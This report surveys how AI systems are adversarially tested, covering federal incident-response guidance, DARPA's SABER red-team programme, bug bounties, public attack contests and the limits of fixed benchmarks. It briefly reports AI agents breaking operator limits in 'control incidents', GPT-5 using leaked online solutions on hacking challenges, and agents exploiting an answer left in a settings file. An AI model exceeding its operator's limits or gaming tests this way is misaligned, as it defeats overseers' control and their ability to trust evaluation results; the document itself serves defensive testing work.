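Giving the attackers freedom can put other people at risk, as the cyber-test incidents of summer 2026 showed. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which companies test AI models.

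The agencies call it a "control incident" when an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. They want testers to build technical barriers, watch for unexpected activity and be able to shut an agent down. Testers should also check that the monitoring works and cannot be tampered with. After an incident, they should tell the people affected, the government and the public, and verify that the barriers hold before restarting.

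Stricter barriers can make a test less realistic, for example by cutting off the internet access that a real attacker would have. For many systems, a good copy of the environment is enough. Chen and colleagues' simulated PayPal moves no money, and testers can return it to any earlier state and replay an attack exactly. When a test needs real equipment, such as a vehicle or a weapon, testers may have to accept a narrower test and report which attacks they did not allow.

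### Who runs such tests

DARPA's programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which Bastian manages, comes close to the procedure for military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, so the risk to military systems in use is largely unknown. The programme is meant to build a model red team and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

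DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) sets out a 24-month plan of repeated exercises. According to SIGNAL Media, the plan starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, which begin with baseline measurements for attackers and defenders. The team then repeats the exercises with drones. It can use physical tricks, electronic warfare, hacking and attacks on the AI itself. In its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA says the attackers will receive details of the vehicles from the start.

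SABER is still at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

The armed forces already run operational tests, which try out equipment under realistic conditions before wide use. These tests can still be static, as Excalibur's was. DARPA's call for bids, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, says the programme will develop a way to attack AI systems for use in operational testing. The Pentagon's operational test office is one of the programme's partners. If the office adopts the methods, facing an adaptive opponent could become a normal part of approving a weapon.

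Software companies have long offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting a weakness. These run all year on the real product and cost little when nobody finds anything. But the company rarely knows how many people tried and failed, so it can't calculate a success rate. An unclaimed reward may mean the product is secure, the reward is too small or nobody looked. Bounty rules also often forbid deceiving the company's staff, which a fraudster might do.

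Public contests count attack attempts. Gray Swan's organisers plan to repeat theirs every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, and CAISI will use the data to improve its own tests. But the contests leave out much of the procedure. Participants attack through one opening the organisers chose, and nobody changes the rules halfway through.

CAISI is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests American and foreign models for security weaknesses and makes voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began in February 2026, supports standards written by industry, shared protocols for agents, and research that includes security tests buyers could use to compare products. So far this has produced guidance and drafts, and companies can still sell an agent by citing its results against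 a fixed list of attacks.

There is wide agreement that AI agents should be tested before deployment and be able to resist attack. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes both among its ten principles for managing AI agents. It also notes that the practices behind the principles vary greatly in maturity.

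### What fixed tests are still good for

Fixed tests are a cheap first filter, because there is no point in paying experts to invent new attacks if an agent falls for well-known ones. Many real attackers also use old methods, so a fixed list that matches their methods gives a fair estimate of the losses they would cause. Engineers can run the same list after every update to catch faults that have come back.

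Fixed-rule tests are the right tool when nobody is adapting. A company that wants to know how well its camera works in fog needs a representative sample of foggy days. In a game small enough to solve, like the form of poker that Cepheus plays, a calculation under fixed rules covers every opponent. A fixed cyber range can also prove that an AI attacker has a dangerous skill.

Fixed tests become less useful over time, partly because the answers leak. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three hacking challenges using solutions posted online. In another case, agents found an answer accidentally left in a settings file. A fixed test stays useful longer if its owners keep some tasks private, block internet access and read the records of runs that score surprisingly well.
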